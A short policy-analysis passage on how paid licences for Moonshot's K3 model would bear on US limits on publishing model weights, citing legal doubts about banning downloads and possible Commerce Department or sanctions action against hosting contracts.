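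Paid licences for Chinese models would hardly change the case for a US limit aimed at misuse, because a criminal can download K3 and ignore the terms. Honest businesses would pay more, so free American models would become more attractive to them and a US limit on publishing weights would harm them more.

The licences would, however, make it easier for Washington to limit the use of Chinese models. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government ban Americans from downloading and running public weights, because the law might treat them as exempt "information". But a hosting contract with Moonshot is clearly a business transaction, so the Commerce Department could try to block it under its supply-chain powers, and sanctions on Moonshot would make it illegal. American cloud companies would then have to stop selling access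 to K3, although anyone who had downloaded the weights would still have them.
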